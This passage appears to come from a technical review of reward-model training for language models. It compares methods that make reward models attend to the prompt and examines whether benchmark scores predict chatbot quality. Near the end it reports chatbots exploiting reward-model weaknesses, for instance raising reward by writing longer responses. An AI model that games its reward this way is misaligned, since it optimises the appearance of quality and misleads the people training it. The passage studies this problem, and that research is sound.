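The ties directly penalize the response-only shortcut. Two borrowed responses often differ in length, and a model that scores the longer one higher incurs a higher loss, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

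The rules produce 14 new comparisons per example, most of them too easy to be useful. The researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. For example, they kept a comparison with one borrowed response only if the model gave the right response a probability of 80% or less. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the original 700,000.

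To check for the shortcut, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added it at random to new responses and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64 responses. The model trained with borrowed responses chose responses containing the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't score the response alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses the details of the prompt, because it can often reject a randomly borrowed response by topic. Borrowing responses from similar prompts would make the training more like a contrast set. But it would also bring back the problem of interchangeable answers, since some borrowed responses would suit both prompts and the model would learn to reject them.

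### Getting more out of same-prompt pairs

Three later methods keep the ordinary preference pairs and change how the model learns from them.

Mao and colleagues reorder the training data using their estimate of the prompt-free gap, the part of a score gap that comes from the responses alone. At each step, their method computes this gap for a batch of pairs, trains only on those where it is small or negative, and returns the rest to the pool to be drawn again later. In their length-biased dataset, for example, pairs with a longer preferred response acquire large gaps as the model learns to favour length. Training then concentrates on pairs whose preferred response is not longer, until the model's preference for length weakens.

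On this dataset, the method raised a small model's RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the other artificial dataset, where an added sentence about length reversed the preference, it raised the average from 46.4% to 51.6%. The model had scored about the same (52.0%) without the added pairs, so the method undid the damage from these pairs, whose labels depended on the prompt, but got no benefit from them. The method also works only if the data contains exceptions to the bias. If the longer response won every time, there would be no pairs to counteract the preference for length.

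Dou and colleagues instead change the network's attention. Their method, AttnRM, splits each conversation into equal-length pieces and uses a language model to identify which ones matter for judging the response. During training, the reward model gets a bonus for attending to those pieces and a penalty for concentrating on a few words within them.

The researchers trained chatbots with AttnRM and with an ordinary reward model, then compared their responses. On requests for help, the AttnRM chatbot won 38% of comparisons and lost 22%. On summaries, it won 62% and lost 29%. A larger gain on summaries would be expected if the reward model had learned to use the prompt, since a summary has to fit a particular text.

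However, more attention to the prompt does not guarantee better use of it. Also, the formula for the bonus, as printed, averages the raw attention scores before the network converts them into shares. Adding the same amount to every raw score would increase the bonus without changing any of the shares, much as a prompt offset leaves rankings unchanged. Dou and colleagues do report that the share of attention going to the conversation increased.

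The most recent of the methods, CARP, relies on the idea that a response which serves a prompt well should reveal what the prompt was. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each and trained a simple decoder to predict the embedding of the prompt from a response. Four responses to one prompt differ in style but share its subject, so the decoder learns to ignore style. Let s(x, y) be the decoder's squared error for prompt x and response y. Training then uses the loss

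loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k [ s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ] ),

where k sets the strength of the new term. Suppose the reward gap is 1, which would normally give a loss of 0.31. If the preferred response reveals the prompt better and the new term is −0.5, the loss rises to 0.47, so the model has to widen the gap. If the preferred response reveals the prompt less well and the term is +0.5, the loss falls to 0.20, and the model has less to learn from the pair. In theory, the result is the ordinary reward minus k × s(x, y).

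The decoder largely ignores style. In 87.7% of cases, its error was lower for the original response than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. It was no better than guessing at telling preferred responses from rejected ones (48.7%), so its error adds information that the preference labels do not contain.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the trained reward model could tell a long on-topic response from a long rewrite that drifted off topic. Accuracy rose from 50.0% with ordinary training to 64.2% with their method. They describe a set of 100 pairs, which would give a standard error of about five percentage points, but exactly 100 pairs could not produce an accuracy of 64.2%.

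Contrast pairs would probably be harder for this method than off-topic rewrites. The squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c is 2 − 2c. If the decoder could recover the RAM question perfectly from "Random Access Memory", its error would be 0 under that question and 2 under an unrelated one with c = 0. Under a prompt inside the similarity band, the error would be only 0.2 to 0.5, so a response that fits a similar prompt but not the given one would receive only a small penalty. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may favour responses that are on topic but factually wrong. It can also penalise a proper refusal, which reveals less about a harmful request than a compliant answer does.

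### What the benchmark gains can tell us

The main results for these four methods don't include scores on contrast instructions, although Liu and colleagues discuss the work of Shen and colleagues. The table gives the accuracies that the papers report, in per cent. "Chat Hard" is the RewardBench category that inspired Focus, the test of off-target answers in RewardBench 2.

| Method | What it changes | Overall accuracy | Chat Hard |
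|---|---|---|---|
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | Adds responses from other prompts | 80.6 → 84.2 | 51.5 → 65.6 |
| Prompt-free gap (Mao and colleagues) | Order of the training pairs | 72 → 82 | 50 → 59 |
| AttnRM (Dou and colleagues) | Attention to relevant text | 58.8 → 60.7 | not reported |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | Adds a prompt-prediction error | 83.2 → 86.8 | 63.4 → 68.9 |

The overall figure is the RewardBench score, except for AttnRM, where it is an average over four preference datasets that the model had not trained on. The rows are not comparable, because the papers used different base models and training data. Two of the papers reran RRM in their own setup, and in both, the new method beat RRM with an 8- or 9-billion-parameter model. With a 2-billion-parameter model, though, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%.

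The gains on Chat Hard are the most relevant to contrast sets. Two of the three ordinary models scored close to chance there, and RRM raised accuracy by 14 points. But each pair of responses appears under only one prompt in RewardBench, so a model could also have improved by learning to judge responses better without using the prompt. Testing all four methods on the same contrast pairs would show whether their scores depend on the prompt, and would require no new training if the researchers have kept their models.

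### Two chatbots trained on StackExchange

Shen and colleagues also tested whether contrast fine-tuning a reward model leads to a better chatbot. They started with a LLaMA-7B model that could already answer StackExchange questions and trained it further in two separate runs, one with the ordinary reward model and one with the contrast fine-tuned version. On StackExchange, contrast fine-tuning had raised the reward model's response consistency from 50.1% to 60.9% and its instruction consistency from 48.2% to 58.4%, while ordinary accuracy had barely changed (67.3% to 67.9%). The experiment did not involve ConvexDA or RewardFusion.

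People then rated the two chatbots' answers to 500 questions. They chose the better answer in each pair and judged separately whether each answer was acceptable. They also rated relevance, usefulness and factuality, with 0% for no, 50% for partly or unsure, and 100% for yes. GPT-4 graded both chatbots from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of difficult questions and follow-ups.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With contrast fine-tuning |
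|---|---|---|
| Answer preferred (%) | 31.1 | 42.2 |
| Answer acceptable (%) | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Answer not acceptable (%) | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| Relevance (%) | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| Usefulness (%) | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Factuality (%) | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| MT-Bench, single questions | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 2.39 | 3.18 |

Raters were unsure which answer was better in the remaining 26.7% of pairs. The improvement in usefulness was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but relevance did not improve. Relevance is the quality closest to the skill of matching answers to questions, so this result gives some reason to doubt that the chatbot benefited from a reward model that was better at that skill.

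But relevance was already at 92%, so it had little room to rise. The raters also judged relevance only by whether an answer was on topic, so an answer about ROM to a question about RAM might well pass. They would mark it down for usefulness, which Shen and colleagues define as being a useful and direct answer.

In one printed example, a user asks whether "lemonade" is countable and whether one can ask for "a lemonade". The chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model says that one cannot, then says that in a restaurant one can. The other chatbot says that the word is usually uncountable but can mean a glass of lemonade. Both answers address the question, but the second is better. Shen and colleagues also observed that the first chatbot's answers tended to become less useful as they went on. Neither problem looks like a failure to match the answer to the prompt.

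The sample size is also in doubt. If 500 questions had each received one verdict, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2, so 31.1% and 26.7% would be impossible. The three preference figures match 19, 14 and 12 verdicts out of 45, though the total could be larger, for example if several people judged each question. The 11-point lead would be almost three standard errors with 500 independent verdicts, but with 45, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 14 would happen by chance about half the time.

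Three more raters with expertise in computer science repeated the evaluation and preferred the contrast-trained chatbot by 43.2% to 31.8%. Their ratings closely matched the earlier ones, which suggests that the result does not depend on who did the rating. But they judged the same two chatbots, so the repeat did not test whether a second training run would give the same result.

Even a reliable difference between these two chatbots could have several causes. Reinforcement learning can give different results each time, and the contrast-trained reward model had seen more training examples. A better experiment would add a third reward model, trained on the same number of extra pairs in the ordinary format, and train several chatbots with each reward model. If the contrast-trained reward model still produced the best chatbots, the format of the pairs would be the likely reason.

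The later methods also produced chatbots that scored better, but in their case this may be mainly because they removed length bias. Liu and colleagues compared their chatbots with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval-2, a test of open-ended requests. With RRM, the win rate adjusted for length rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, and the average response became 29% shorter. ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from the rest of the score, raised the adjusted rate to 48.3%, more than three quarters of the gain with RRM.

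### Whether a better test score means a better chatbot

The evidence so far suggests that reward-model tests reliably predict the quality of the resulting chatbot only under some conditions. This limits how much they can increase trust in a single pair of runs.

Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 in two ways. They first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The correlation was lower for Focus, the category closest to a contrast set. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, none of which directly tests the skill that Focus measures.

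Malik and colleagues then used each of 17 reward models to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The weakest reward models produced worse chatbots, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse chatbots because they came from a different base model than the chatbot or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. They conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

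If the same holds for StackExchange, the 0.6-point difference in ordinary accuracy between Shen and colleagues' two reward models should hardly have mattered. The difference between their chatbots would then have to come from chance or from something ordinary accuracy does not measure, such as consistency.

Other recent studies mostly agree that general benchmarks are poor guides to reinforcement learning. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained chatbots with 17 reward models. Scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the chatbots' performance, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Scores on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. A benchmark may therefore predict performance well when it measures the skill the chatbot needs,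 although a little caution is warranted when its developers also choose the evaluation. *Personalized RewardBench* found a weaker link, with a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and if only six were ranked, chance could easily have produced them.

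Reward models with similar accuracy can also have very different effects on the chatbot they train. *R-Align* (2026) took two language-model judges that do about equally well on three preference benchmarks and used each to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one chatbot kept improving while the other's performance collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better chatbot. Whether the chatbot could exploit the reward model's weaknesses mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the chatbot raised its reward by writing longer responses, which happened much less with a 72-billion-parameter one.

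This last result gives some reason to care about contrast sets, because they can detect weaknesses like a preference for longer responses regardless of the prompt. But nobody appears to have measured contrast consistency for a range of reward models and compared it with the quality of the chatbots trained with them.

Such a study would have to take account of the argument in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that some wrong rankings do no harm to the chatbot's training and a few even help. Ordinary accuracy counts them all as equally bad. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do. Across three families of language models, these versions usually predicted chatbot performance better than plain accuracy did, though their correlation with performance could still be weak.

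The same reasoning applies to contrast pairs, because a chatbot is more likely to confuse RAM with ROM than to summarise the wrong article. A researcher could estimate how likely each mistake is by computing the chatbot's probability of producing the swapped response under each prompt. Weighting the pairs by this probability would focus the test on errors that reinforcement learning could reward.
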